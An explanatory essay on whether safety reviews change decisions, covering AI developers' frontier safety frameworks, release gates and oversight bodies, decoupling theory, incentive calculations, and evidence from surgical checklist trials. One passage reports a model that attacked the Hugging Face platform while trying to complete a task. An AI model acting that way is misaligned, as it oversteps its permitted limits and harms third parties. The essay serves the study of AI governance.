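# Do safety review checklists change decisions in AI development and funding?

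## What a safety review is and how it could change a decision

A safety review checks a project or an AI model against written questions or criteria before someone decides whether to fund the project or release the model. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test new models for dangerous abilities before offering them to the public. Some research funders ask applicants to describe the risks of their work before awarding funding. A review may use a checklist, a fixed list of items that staff must answer or confirm before work continues, or it may rely on longer reports and a committee's judgement. Either kind can end in formal completion, where staff finish the paperwork but the decision is the same as it would have been without the review.

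The larger developers began to put their release reviews in writing in 2023. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025. Most of these policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stated safeguards. A threshold usually comes with an if-then commitment that, if a model reaches that level, the developer will have the safeguards in place or stop work. Nine of the twelve policies contain conditions for halting a deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Outside groups score the quality of these policies, and California's SB 53 requires large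 developers to publish and follow one, but even a good policy only states what a company intends to do.

### One model through a release review

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out steps detailed enough to follow a model from its first tests to its launch. The model Astra went through these steps when OpenAI assessed it in August and September 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had begun to rewrite the rules.

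Staff first establish that the framework covers the model. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, some agents that only employees use, and major changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Testers then run automated tests that approximate dangerous abilities, each with a warning score set in advance. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way to draw them out. If the automated scores leave doubt, the company can add "deep dives": attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies, or tests by outside evaluators.

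The scores go into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, compares the report with two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The group makes what the framework calls a holistic judgement rather than relying on the scores alone, which leaves room for caution and for disagreement about the result.

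Astra is an example of this caution. Early tests did not prove that the model was Critical, but the results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule it out, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was the first to meet the threshold.

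The next step is to choose safeguards. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. For Critical cyber ability, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what would count as adequate. Staff list the ways harm could occur, match each to a safeguard, and choose how to measure whether the safeguard works. They might train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor its use, or limit access to trusted customers. A Safeguards Report describes all this and the remaining risk.

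The advisory group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a different kind of launch. Under the framework, it should also keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Such a review will more often alter the conditions of a launch than prevent one, so counting refusals would miss much of its effect. The review may also change little, because OpenAI expects that most deployments will need few safeguards beyond those it has already built.

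The group's recommendation goes to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the release decision and accepts any remaining risk. This is the release gate, the point a model cannot pass without approval from someone with authority. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. When the model launches, OpenAI publishes a system card, which reports the tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, also requires the company to record why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and what would undermine that reasoning. Outsiders therefore see the reasoning after the decision is made, and sometimes in redacted form.

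### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depends on the leadership it advises. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can make decisions without it. The group cannot delay a launch by withholding its view. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out that version 2 of the company's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, did not name the group's members.

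The board is outside that chain, but it can reverse a decision or order a different course. In an account of its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee has authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair in 2024, when chief executive Sam Altman left it. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware bar the directors from weighing shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions. These powers are substantial, but the framework does not require the board to approve a release, so the executive's decision stands unless the board acts.

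Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, whose version 3.4 (2026) took effect in July, has instead centred on Risk Reports since version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) says these reports quantify risk across all its deployed models, so they cover more than a single launch. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that they also give the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy models.

In one special case, Anthropic needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. This applies when the company justifies proceeding partly by marginal risk, meaning the danger its model adds to what other developers' models already create. The Trust has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors. At OpenAI, by contrast, a launch can go ahead without any action by the board. Since April 2026 the Trust can also ask for an external review of a Risk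 Report, and it approves the choice of reviewers. These review powers let it scrutinise a decision but not veto it.

OpenAI's framework also has a marginal-risk clause, which lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must disclose the adjustment publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. The adjustment goes through the usual recommendation and decision process.

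Google DeepMind bases its framework on thresholds it calls "Critical Capability Levels", grouped into misuse, machine-learning research, and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). METR lists version 3.0 of the framework among the policies with conditions for halting both deployment and development. A halting condition specifies when work should stop, but does not by itself establish who decides when it has been met or who can overrule that person. Those powers affect the outcome as much as the threshold does.

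### One grant through a review

Grant reviews follow a similar process, but different people run them. In a hypothetical case, a university team asks a foundation for $500,000 to train a model that designs new antibiotics, and the scientific referees like the proposal. The foundation then asks for a risk statement explaining who the work could harm, how, and what the team will do about it. The team answers that the same model could propose poisons, and that it plans to publish the model openly, as is usual in its field.

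A panel reads the statement and asks why the whole model has to be public. The team changes its plan and decides to publish the paper and the tested antibiotics, but share the model only with laboratories that apply for access. The panel accepts this and reports to the foundation, which writes the access rule into the grant agreement and releases the money. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review is a real example of this process, in which applicants must go through such a panel before they receive funding.

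Unlike OpenAI's advisory group, the foundation controls money that the applicants want, and it does not answer to them. This advantage weakens once it has paid, unless it pays in instalments and checks at each one that the access rule still holds. A review panel can question a proposal's purpose if it sees the proposal early. If it meets after the foundation has announced its winners, it will find it easier to ask for small changes.

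### Six levels of effect

"Did the review change anything?" can mean at least six things, and a review may reach one level without reaching the others.

1. Form completed. The antibiotic team files its risk statement, or OpenAI's staff submit a Capabilities Report.
2. Risk noticed. Someone learns of a danger, or takes a known one more seriously. The early tests of Astra did this when OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability.
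3. Plan changed. OpenAI paused work on Astra that fell short of stricter security controls, and the pause was still in place on 18 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.
4. Resources moved. Money, staff or computing power goes to safety. Constantin put the cost of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% in computing overhead.
5. Decision changed. Someone with authority refuses, delays or alters a release or a grant. In the invented case, the foundation pays only on condition that the team restricts access to its model.
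6. Harm reduced. A person who would have used the antibiotic model to make a poison cannot get hold of it.

A completed form proves only the first level. It can be evidence for the second if it records a danger that earlier documents leave out, but a team may just as well write down what it already knew. A researcher needs the old plan to show that the plan changed, and a budget or staffing record from before the review to show that resources moved.

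Even then, the review may not be the cause. The OpenAI examples at the third and fourth levels came in the weeks after one of its models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. The company had an obvious reason to tighten its controls, whether or not a framework required it. The sixth level is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe the attacks that would have followed a release that never happened.

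### The counterfactual

Each of these cases lacks the counterfactual, which is what people would have decided without a review. A worked example shows how much this matters.

Suppose a company's board reviews 40 releases in a year and blocks 2, both of them unreliable models that their product managers had already decided to hold. The block rate is 5%, but the board had no effect on releases, because the same 38 models would have gone out without it.

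Now suppose that ten of the other 38 teams expected a refusal and changed their plans before they came to the board. Some added monitoring, and others restricted access. The board approved all ten. They appear in the record as approvals, yet each launch went differently because the board existed. The number of releases that the board affected is therefore

(blocks − blocks that would have happened anyway) + launches that teams changed because they expected a refusal.

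| Would the 2 blocked models have been held anyway? | Teams that changed plans in advance | Releases affected |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, both | 0 | 0 |
| No, neither | 0 | 2 |
| Yes, both | 10 | 10 |
| No, neither | 10 | 12 |

All four rows produce the same public record of 40 reviews and 2 blocks, yet the share of releases that review actually changed ranges from zero to 30%. A board that never blocks anything is just as hard to judge, because it may be powerless, or teams may know its standards well enough to meet them before applying.

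The same scepticism applies to the ten teams as to the two blocks. If six of them would have added the monitoring anyway because a large customer had demanded it, only four should be counted. A team that fears a refusal might also split a large release into small updates that escape review, in which case the board would have changed the launch without making anyone safer. OpenAI guards against one version of this by extending its framework to incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability.

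Under OpenAI's framework, staff are to anticipate the review by starting on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before the advisory group has made a formal finding. If they do, the group may have few changes left to request when it receives the report, and anyone judging the framework by the minutes of that meeting would underestimate its effect.

The cleanest way to measure whether reviews change decisions would be to randomly assign some projects to review and compare the decisions with those on similar projects that weren't reviewed. A funder with hundreds of small grants could do this, but a developer with a handful of flagship models a year has too few to compare, and few people would want it to leave some of them unreviewed. For releases, the next best evidence is usually a comparison between a launch plan dated before the review and what the company then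 did. This comparison still misses the review's influence on the plan itself if the team wrote it with the review board in mind.

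## Theories of why reviews bind or become formalities

A developer releases too few models for a controlled trial, so researchers need theory to predict where a review is likely to matter. Sociologists and workplace-safety researchers have given several reasons to expect reviews to become formalities. There are also good reasons to expect some reviews to constrain decisions, and the two sets of reasons lead to different predictions.

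### Procedures adopted because outsiders expect them

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt offices, rules and procedures because a respectable organisation is expected to have them. These expectations come from public opinion, law and the courts' ideas of negligence. An organisation gains trust and funding by adopting the expected structures and looks careless without them, whether or not they improve its work. A building needs no-smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, "regardless of their enforcement". An economic forecast can help a plan win investors even if nobody reads or believes it, and if the plan fails, the managers can cite the forecast as evidence that they were prudent.

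These structures can get in the way of the work. General rules fit particular cases badly, and following them takes time and money, but dropping them would damage the organisation's reputation. The organisation can avoid both problems by decoupling, which means separating its stated policy from what it does. Managers delegate the work to professionals and don't look closely, describe goals vaguely, and collect little data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, a hospital's stated goal is to treat patients rather than cure them. Inspections become ceremonial, and boards and accreditors accept credentials at face value because everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith.

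An AI company could follow the same path. Under pressure from governments and investors, it sets up a safety committee and publishes thresholds. Then a bad test result threatens a launch date. Without anyone lying, the company can keep the committee and still launch on time if it words the threshold loosely, lets the launch team judge its own safeguards, and gives the committee a summary it has no time to check. A foundation's review could also become a formality without anyone lying if the foundation asks every applicant for a risk statement, checks only that the box contains text, and never asks whether the team did what it wrote.

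Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where outsiders find it hard to judge the product. A buyer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to tell whether a school has taught its pupils well. A model's safety is also hard to judge, since the model may work perfectly for customers and still help an attacker.

Their article supports its argument with examples but does not test it, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. When large American corporations came under pressure in the late 1980s and early 1990s to show that they could control their managers, many adopted programmes to buy back their own shares. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining institutional decoupling*, studied why some carried the programmes out while others left them mostly symbolic. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinationals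 and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Some did so on purpose, but in others the gap between policy and practice emerged without anyone planning it, so a review that has become a formality is poor evidence of bad faith.

### Following the policy and missing its purpose

A company can also do everything its policy requires and achieve little. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished policy–practice decoupling, where people do not carry out the policy, from means–ends decoupling, where they carry it out but it has little to do with the goal. They argued that means–ends decoupling has become the more common and consequential of the two.

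Demands for transparency make it harder to adopt a policy and then ignore it, so staff carry it out. If nobody can see whether the activity produces the intended result, managers monitor the activity instead. Bromley and Powell expected this to make organisations more complex, keep them in constant reform, and often divert resources from their main goals.

Suppose a developer runs every test its framework promises, hires people to track the tests, and revises the framework twice a year. Suppose also that the tests cover chemistry questions, while the real danger is that the model can break into computer networks. An inspector would find full compliance, but the public would be no safer. The developer might delay a launch to finish the tests, which would change a decision without reducing harm. Similarly, a grant panel could reject a harmless project because its risk statement is clumsy and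 fund a dangerous one because its statement is well written.

Both types can occur in one organisation. A study of four large companies in Greenland, co-authored by Hasle of the University of Southern Denmark, found policy–practice decoupling at the top and means–ends decoupling at the local level. A researcher who interviewed only executives, or only the people doing the work, would have found only one type.

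### Audits and courts

Outside checks can become formalities too. Power's *The Audit Society* traces the spread of auditing from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, and attributes it to political demands for accountability. Organisations respond by recording their procedures and performance in a form that auditors can check. Auditors examine these internal controls, which are easier to inspect than the work itself, and the public takes a clean result as assurance about the work. Power argues that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver. An auditor could confirm that a release committee met, read a report and signed the minutes without knowing whether the tests would have caught a dangerous ability. Similarly, a grants auditor could confirm that every file contains a risk statement.

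Lauren Edelman, who studied law and organisations, gave reasons to doubt that courts would do better. America's Civil Rights Act banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it. According to the summary of her 1992 article in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, this left employers to interpret the term and measure their own compliance. They created visible structures such as anti-discrimination policies and complaint procedures, which personnel professionals helped to spread. Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) argued that courts came to defer to these structures as signs of compliance, which means that employers had in effect helped to write the standard that judges applied to them.

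The same could happen with a law that tells AI developers to take "appropriate" precautions. The leading companies might choose the tests, departing employees might take them to other firms, and a court might eventually ask whether a defendant did what the industry normally does. If a funder asks for "responsible research" without saying what that involves, universities may supply a standard paragraph that panels learn to accept. Governments may not object to such formalities. *Do policymakers mean what they say?* challenges the usual assumption that officials who promote a practice expect organisations to take it seriously.

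### Safety work that does not make work safer

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, found a similar problem in workplaces. "Safety work" is whatever people do mainly to manage safety, such as risk assessments, while the "safety of work" is the prevention of injury. Prevented injuries are very hard to measure, so firms use evidence of safety work instead. A firm without this evidence could not convince outsiders that it was doing enough, and might be unable to do business. Firms therefore have reason to continue safety work even when it prevents no injuries.

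*Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, traced the steps by which paperwork is supposed to make work safer. An induction course, for example, must change what workers know, that knowledge must change how they act, and the new behaviour must make the job safer. Organisations also do safety work to satisfy an inspector, to show themselves that they care, or to keep a management system running. Provan had come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product.

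For a release review to work, a test result has to reach someone with authority, that person has to change the model or restrict who can use it, and the change has to stop an attacker. For a grant, the steps run from a risk statement to what a laboratory does, perhaps years later. Either process can fail at any step. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) reported that line managers' objectives took priority over safety professionals' advice. An accurate review could fail in the same way if its reviewers can only advise. Rae nevertheless told the inspectors that safety work sometimes makes a big difference, though it is hard to know when.

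### How a review can change a decision

A review can change a decision by directing attention. People preparing a launch spend most of their time on whether the product works, and a required question about misuse makes somebody think about who might abuse it. The foundation's question did this for the antibiotic team in the earlier example. Directing attention helps most with dangers that nobody has considered, and much less with those the team already knows about and has decided to accept.

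Deadlines can free up resources for safety work. Suppose a safety team wants six engineers for two months to build a monitoring system. Normally it competes with every other team that wants engineers, and the only benefit it can offer is preventing an accident. If the company will not launch without the monitoring, the product manager also wants those engineers on the project, so the review has moved resources before the committee meets. A funder can get a similar result by withholding an instalment until a team has set up controlled access to its model. This works only if people believe the deadline will be enforced. If they expect a waiver, the engineers will stay where they are.

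A written rule also helps internal critics. An employee who says that a model seems unsafe sets her judgement against her manager's. If the company has promised a particular safeguard, she can point out that it is missing, and the manager must either supply it or defend an exception. Meyer and Rowan similarly wrote that failing to adopt the expected structures strengthens "internal dissidents". They also argued that the good faith in decoupled organisations is not fraudulent, because people who publicly support a structure often commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. A company that creates a safety team for show still has to hire people for it, and some of them will take the job seriously.

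When a company drafts its safety policy, nobody knows which launch it will delay, so strict rules seem easy to accept. Once a model is ready to launch, managers have a revenue forecast and perhaps a public launch date, and they will be tempted to interpret ambiguous evidence generously. A standard written earlier leaves them less room for that.

### The argument for if-then commitments

If-then commitments extend this reasoning to dangers that may never arise. Proponents, including METR, start from the disagreement between people who expect AI systems to become catastrophically dangerous soon and want development to slow down, and people who think it is too early to guard against abilities that no model has. Both groups can accept a promise that applies only if tests show a real danger, for example that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The promise should be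 little burden to those who doubt this will ever happen, since they expect to do little beyond testing, and it gives those who expect it soon a plan before they need one.

Proponents see commercial advantages too. A company that knows which safeguard its next model will need can start building it now. Because the company can't release the model without the safeguard, it has a commercial reason to fund safety research. Other companies can copy a commitment that works, and legislators can later make it compulsory.

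Sceptics can reply that the developer usually writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it, so it has much the same freedom as Edelman's employers. The tests may also miss the ability. And the promise is easy to accept because it requires little of the company at first, which makes it weak evidence that the company will keep it when doing so becomes difficult. A defender would say that even a vague public promise gives employees and outsiders something to hold the company to, and that later versions can be more precise. Later versions can also be weaker, as in 2026, when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause.

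### The choice facing a company whose model fails

Suppose that a model fails its review and that adding the missing safeguard would take three months. A company that cares only about its own finances will comply if

G < (p × F) + T + H

- G is the gain from releasing now instead of in three months.
- p is the chance that someone catches the company breaking its rule.
- F is the penalty if that happens, such as a fine or a lost contract.
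- T is the expected loss of trust among customers, staff and investors.
- H is the expected harm to the company itself, for instance from lawsuits or an attack on its own systems.

In a hypothetical case, a company would gain $120 million by breaking the rule and releasing now. It would also face a 20% chance of a $200 million penalty, which is an expected cost of $40 million. It expects to lose another $50 million from reduced trust and $40 million from harm to itself. The total expected cost of $130 million exceeds the gain by only $10 million, but that is enough for the company to wait.

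Then a competitor releases an equally capable model without the safeguard. Customers who would have waited start to leave, so the gain from releasing rises to $200 million. The loss of trust falls to $30 million because buyers have seen another company do the same. The expected harm also falls to $30 million, since some attackers will use the competitor's model instead. Breaking the rule now costs $100 million, so the company releases the model, though neither the model nor the policy has changed.

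| Situation (figures in $ million) | Gain | Expected penalty | Loss of trust | Harm to company | Total cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No competing release | 120 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 130 | Wait |
| Competitor releases | 200 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 | Release |
| Competitor releases, penalty raised to 750 | 200 | 150 | 30 | 30 | 210 | Wait |

After the competitor's release, the company would wait only if the penalty exceeded $700 million at the same chance of getting caught, or if that chance exceeded 70% at the original penalty. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause eases the rule in exactly this situation.

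When both companies have a model that failed review and face these same figures, each will wait only if it expects the other to wait. Public commitments could help by giving each company some confidence that the other will. But if releasing first were worth $150 million instead of $120 million, each would release regardless of what it expected the other to do, and a promise to wait would need to carry a larger penalty for breaking it.

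The calculation leaves out harm to people outside the company. The risk of an attack that cost hospitals $1 billion would not affect the company's choice unless a court, an insurer or angry customers could make it bear some of the cost. The people estimating p and H may also be the people who want to launch, and they would then have a strong incentive to underestimate both.

With the same figures, the review causes a delay only when the gain from release is between $60 million and $130 million. Without a review, the company would face no penalty and might lose only $20 million in trust, because it would have broken no promise. Adding the $40 million of expected harm brings the total to $60 million, so the company would wait on its own for any gain below that. Above $130 million, it would release despite the review. A review can also work without any threat, if it uncovers a danger that raises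 the company's own estimate of H.

A grant holder that breaks a funder's rule may lose only the unpaid part of the grant. If the funder still holds $200,000 and has a 50% chance of discovering that the team broke its access rule, the expected penalty is $100,000. After the last payment, the funder can penalize the team only if it can reclaim the money or refuse the team's next application.

### Predictions that evidence can test

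If reviews work in these ways, five features should make them more likely to change decisions.

1. Specific criteria. A company can reinterpret "adequate protection" more easily than a rule that names a test, a score and a safeguard. Specific rules also make breaches easier to catch, which raises p. Means–ends decoupling is the danger here, since a company may pass the named test and ignore everything outside it.
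2. Early timing. Changing a plan costs less before a team has spent its budget or announced a date. Reviews at the design stage should therefore produce more changes than reviews in the week before launch.
3. Independent reviewers. People who do not depend on the launch team for their jobs should report more failures when they examine the same model. If Power is right, independence will help little when reviewers see only the paperwork.
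4. Power to refuse. Teams have more reason to fix problems in advance if the reviewers can stop them. Taking that power away should reduce these early changes as well as the number of refusals.
5. Penalties. Larger expected penalties should increase compliance, especially after a competitor's release. They may also discourage honest reporting. Provan described field staff at one company who said they reported only what they could not hide, and testers who fear the consequences of a bad result might likewise search less hard for one.

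Meyer and Rowan's theory instead predicts that reviews will spread wherever outside pressure is strong and look much alike on paper, while practice varies from one company to the next. If most reviews are ceremonial, a stricter written rule should have little effect on what companies release.

Comparing companies with strict and lax reviews will not settle whether strict reviews change decisions, because a cautious company may choose a strict review and would have behaved cautiously without it. Following one company before and after it changes a rule is more informative, as is assigning the features of a review at random and seeing whether people decide differently.

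## Experiments on checklists, codes of ethics and auditors

Hospitals can test checklists on a scale that AI developers cannot. They carry out thousands of similar operations a year and learn within weeks whether a patient has died or had a complication. Researchers have therefore been able to measure whether using a checklist reduces deaths and complications. Experiments outside medicine have tested weaker interventions, such as showing developers a code of ethics, and stronger ones, such as changing who pays an auditor.

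### Three large studies of the surgical checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a checklist for surgical teams. Staff go through its 19 items aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm who the patient is and where the surgeon will operate, check that the patient has had any antibiotics needed, and count the sponges. Team members introduce themselves by name and role, and the surgeon describes what might go wrong.

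*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before eight hospitals adopted the checklist with 3,955 who had it afterwards. The hospitals ranged from a rural one in Tanzania to a university centre in Seattle. The share of patients with a complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

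The paper does not report confidence intervals, the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well. A rough calculation from its totals gives 95% intervals of 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points for the fall in complications and 0.2 to 1.2 points for the fall in deaths. The true uncertainty may be larger, because this calculation ignores differences between hospitals.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison hospitals working without the checklist over the same months, so anything else that improved surgery in that period would look like an effect of the checklist. The investigators kept the study under a year to limit this problem. The hospitals also received more than a checklist. The investigators told each local leader where the hospital's practice was deficient, helped to train staff and visited every site, and hospital managers had to support the project.

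Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Data collectors watched 37.5% of the operations, and their presence did not explain the fall in complications. But unobserved teams also knew about the study.

If the checklist caused the improvements at individual hospitals, it seems to have worked in more than one way. At one hospital, correct use of antibiotics rose from 30% to 96% of operations, and infections at the site of surgery fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, as one would expect if the checklist reminded staff of a step they often missed. At another, staff already completed all six measured safety steps in 94% of operations, and this figure did not change, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork might explain that drop, or something unrelated to the checklist might.

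A 2015 study by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, used a stronger design. The researchers introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals, one specialty at a time and in random order. Each specialty served as its own control until it started using the checklist. If complications had fallen in every specialty in the same month, including those not yet using the checklist, the checklist would have been an unlikely cause.

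Complications affected 19.9% of the 2,212 procedures before the checklist. The rate was 7.5 percentage points lower (95% interval 5.5 to 9.5) across all 3,083 procedures after it, and 8.4 points lower (6.3 to 10.5) across the 2,263 in which staff used all three parts of the checklist. The 7.5-point reduction is the better estimate of the effect of introducing a checklist, because it includes the operations in which staff skipped some or all of it. The death rate fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

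*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, criticised the trial because its groups differed in their mix of surgery and anaesthesia, and because Haugen and colleagues did not examine why staff failed to use the checklist in about a quarter of cases. Orthopaedic operations made up 33% of procedures before the checklist and 55% of those with it. After Haugen and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the odds of a complication were still 1.84 times as high without the checklist (1.27 to 2.65). But they randomised only five specialties, and could adjust only for recorded differences.

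The same review describes a smaller trial in India, where Chaudhary and colleagues assigned 700 individual patients at random to surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths, bleeding and wound problems fell, but the total complication rate did not. The surgical teams knew which patients were in which group, and may have carried habits from one to the other.

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgery in two three-month periods, one ending three months before each hospital adopted a checklist and the other starting three months after. The data covered 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 procedures.

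The adjusted death rate fell only slightly, from 0.71% to 0.65%, as did the complication rate, from 3.86% to 3.82%. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. Among 101 hospitals, chance alone would produce about five significant differences.

| Study | Design | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Before and after, 8 hospitals in 8 countries | 11.0% to 7.0% (rough interval for the fall: 2.7 to 5.3 points) | 1.5% to 0.8% (rough interval for the fall: 0.2 to 1.2 points) |
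| Haugen and colleagues | Random order of introduction, 5 specialties in 2 hospitals | Down 7.5 points from 19.9% (5.5 to 9.5) | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after, 101 hospitals | 3.86% to 3.82%; odds ratio 0.97 (0.90 to 1.03) | 0.71% to 0.65%; odds ratio 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that the outcome became less likely. The Ontario confidence interval for deaths runs from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise, so the checklist may have saved some lives there. The interval rules out anything close to the halving of deaths in the eight-hospital study. The interval for complications rules out a fall in the odds of more than about 10%.

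### The dispute over Ontario

Bryce Taylor and Richard Reznick, who had led the Toronto part of the eight-hospital study, objected at once. With two Scottish colleagues, they argued in Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* that Urbach and colleagues had measured too early, since teams need a long period of education and practice. Nobody audited the hospitals' reports of compliance. Some surgeons, including some at Urbach's own institution, had needed repeated reminders to take the checklist seriously. Most operations in Ontario were also low-risk day cases or short stays, which could hide a benefit for sicker patients.

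The Ontario data can partly test the last of these objections. The death rate fell from 1.71% to 1.58% among patients admitted to hospital and from 4.51% to 4.12% among emergency cases. These are relative falls of about 8% and 9%, and neither was statistically significant, so including low-risk cases does not seem to have masked a large effect. The objection about timing is harder to dismiss because the main comparison ended six months after each hospital adopted the checklist, although using longer or shorter periods gave similar results.

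The critics also made mistakes. They described the eight-hospital study as controlled, although it had no control group, and they read a P value of 0.07 in the Ontario data as 93% confidence that 70 people had died for lack of a checklist. A P value measures how surprising the data would be if the checklist had no effect, not the probability that it saved lives.

In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues replied to critics that they had used the same before-and-after method as the studies that reported large benefits, yet few of the critics considered that the checklist might not work. They also thought the earlier result was too large to be plausible. Earlier research suggested that far fewer than half of surgical deaths are preventable even with perfect care, and North American hospitals had required several of the checklist items for years.

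That last point may explain part of the difference between the studies. A reminder to give antibiotics can do little where people already give them. In the eight-hospital study, the death rate at the four hospitals in rich countries fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not statistically significant, and most of the fall in deaths came from the hospitals in poorer countries. But this does not explain the result in Norway, a rich country where complications fell by more than a third.

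The studies also counted different things. Haugen and colleagues included minor complications, which doctors coded when patients left hospital. Urbach and colleagues used administrative records, which they acknowledged capture complications less well, and 61% of the procedures they studied were day surgery. Deaths are harder to miscount but rarer, so a modest effect on them is difficult to detect.

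### Recorded and observed completion

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations between April and June 2010, and in at least 98% in every period after that. If these figures are right, the checklist did little for patients in Ontario. But staff may have ticked boxes for checks they had not made, in which case the study measured the effect of requiring hospitals to report checklist use, rather than the effect of using the checklist. Leape, a Harvard physician, questioned the reported compliance in an editorial accompanying the study, as did The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

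Video gives the clearest measurement of the gap between recorded and actual checklist completion. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) recorded 45 gynaecological operations in a Copenhagen operating room in 2021 for *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* and compared the recordings with the patients' electronic records. Staff completed 89% of the checklist items (84 to 94) according to the records, but 47% (43 to 50) according to the video.

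The team did the first two of the three checks in every operation, so an inspector who asked only whether those checks took place would have found perfect compliance. The check before the first cut had eight items in this hospital and typically took about 40 seconds. On average, 76% of the people in the room stopped what they were doing to take part in the checks.

These figures may somewhat overstate the gap, because the researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, and a nurse might have checked an allergy silently. On the other hand, everyone in the room had agreed to be recorded, and people are unlikely to be more careless than usual when they know they are on camera. The study covers one room in one hospital, so its percentages should not be applied to Ontario.

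Other hospitals have similar gaps. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* found the mandatory form in 93% of patients' charts, but staff had ticked every item in only 22%. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) reported in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* that hospitals in the state said the checklist was standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested that they used it inconsistently.

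Canadian staff gave some of the reasons in 2011 interviews for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014). The 51 interviewees were nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, 17 of them in Ontario. Most said that teams went through the list inconsistently, and several said that colleagues marked it complete when it was not. One surgeon said that nurses lean towards ticking the box because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation went ahead. Staff filling in the form were thus reporting on themselves, and an honest answer could get them into trouble.

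According to the interviews, the checklist also lost some of its content. Hospitals rewrote it to fit existing routines and often removed the moments when the whole team had to talk to one another. Many staff first heard of it through a letter or memo, had little training, and saw no consequences for ignoring it. Only 22 of the 607 doctors invited took part, so these views may not be typical. Urbach also co-wrote the study, although the findings support his critics at least as much as they support him.

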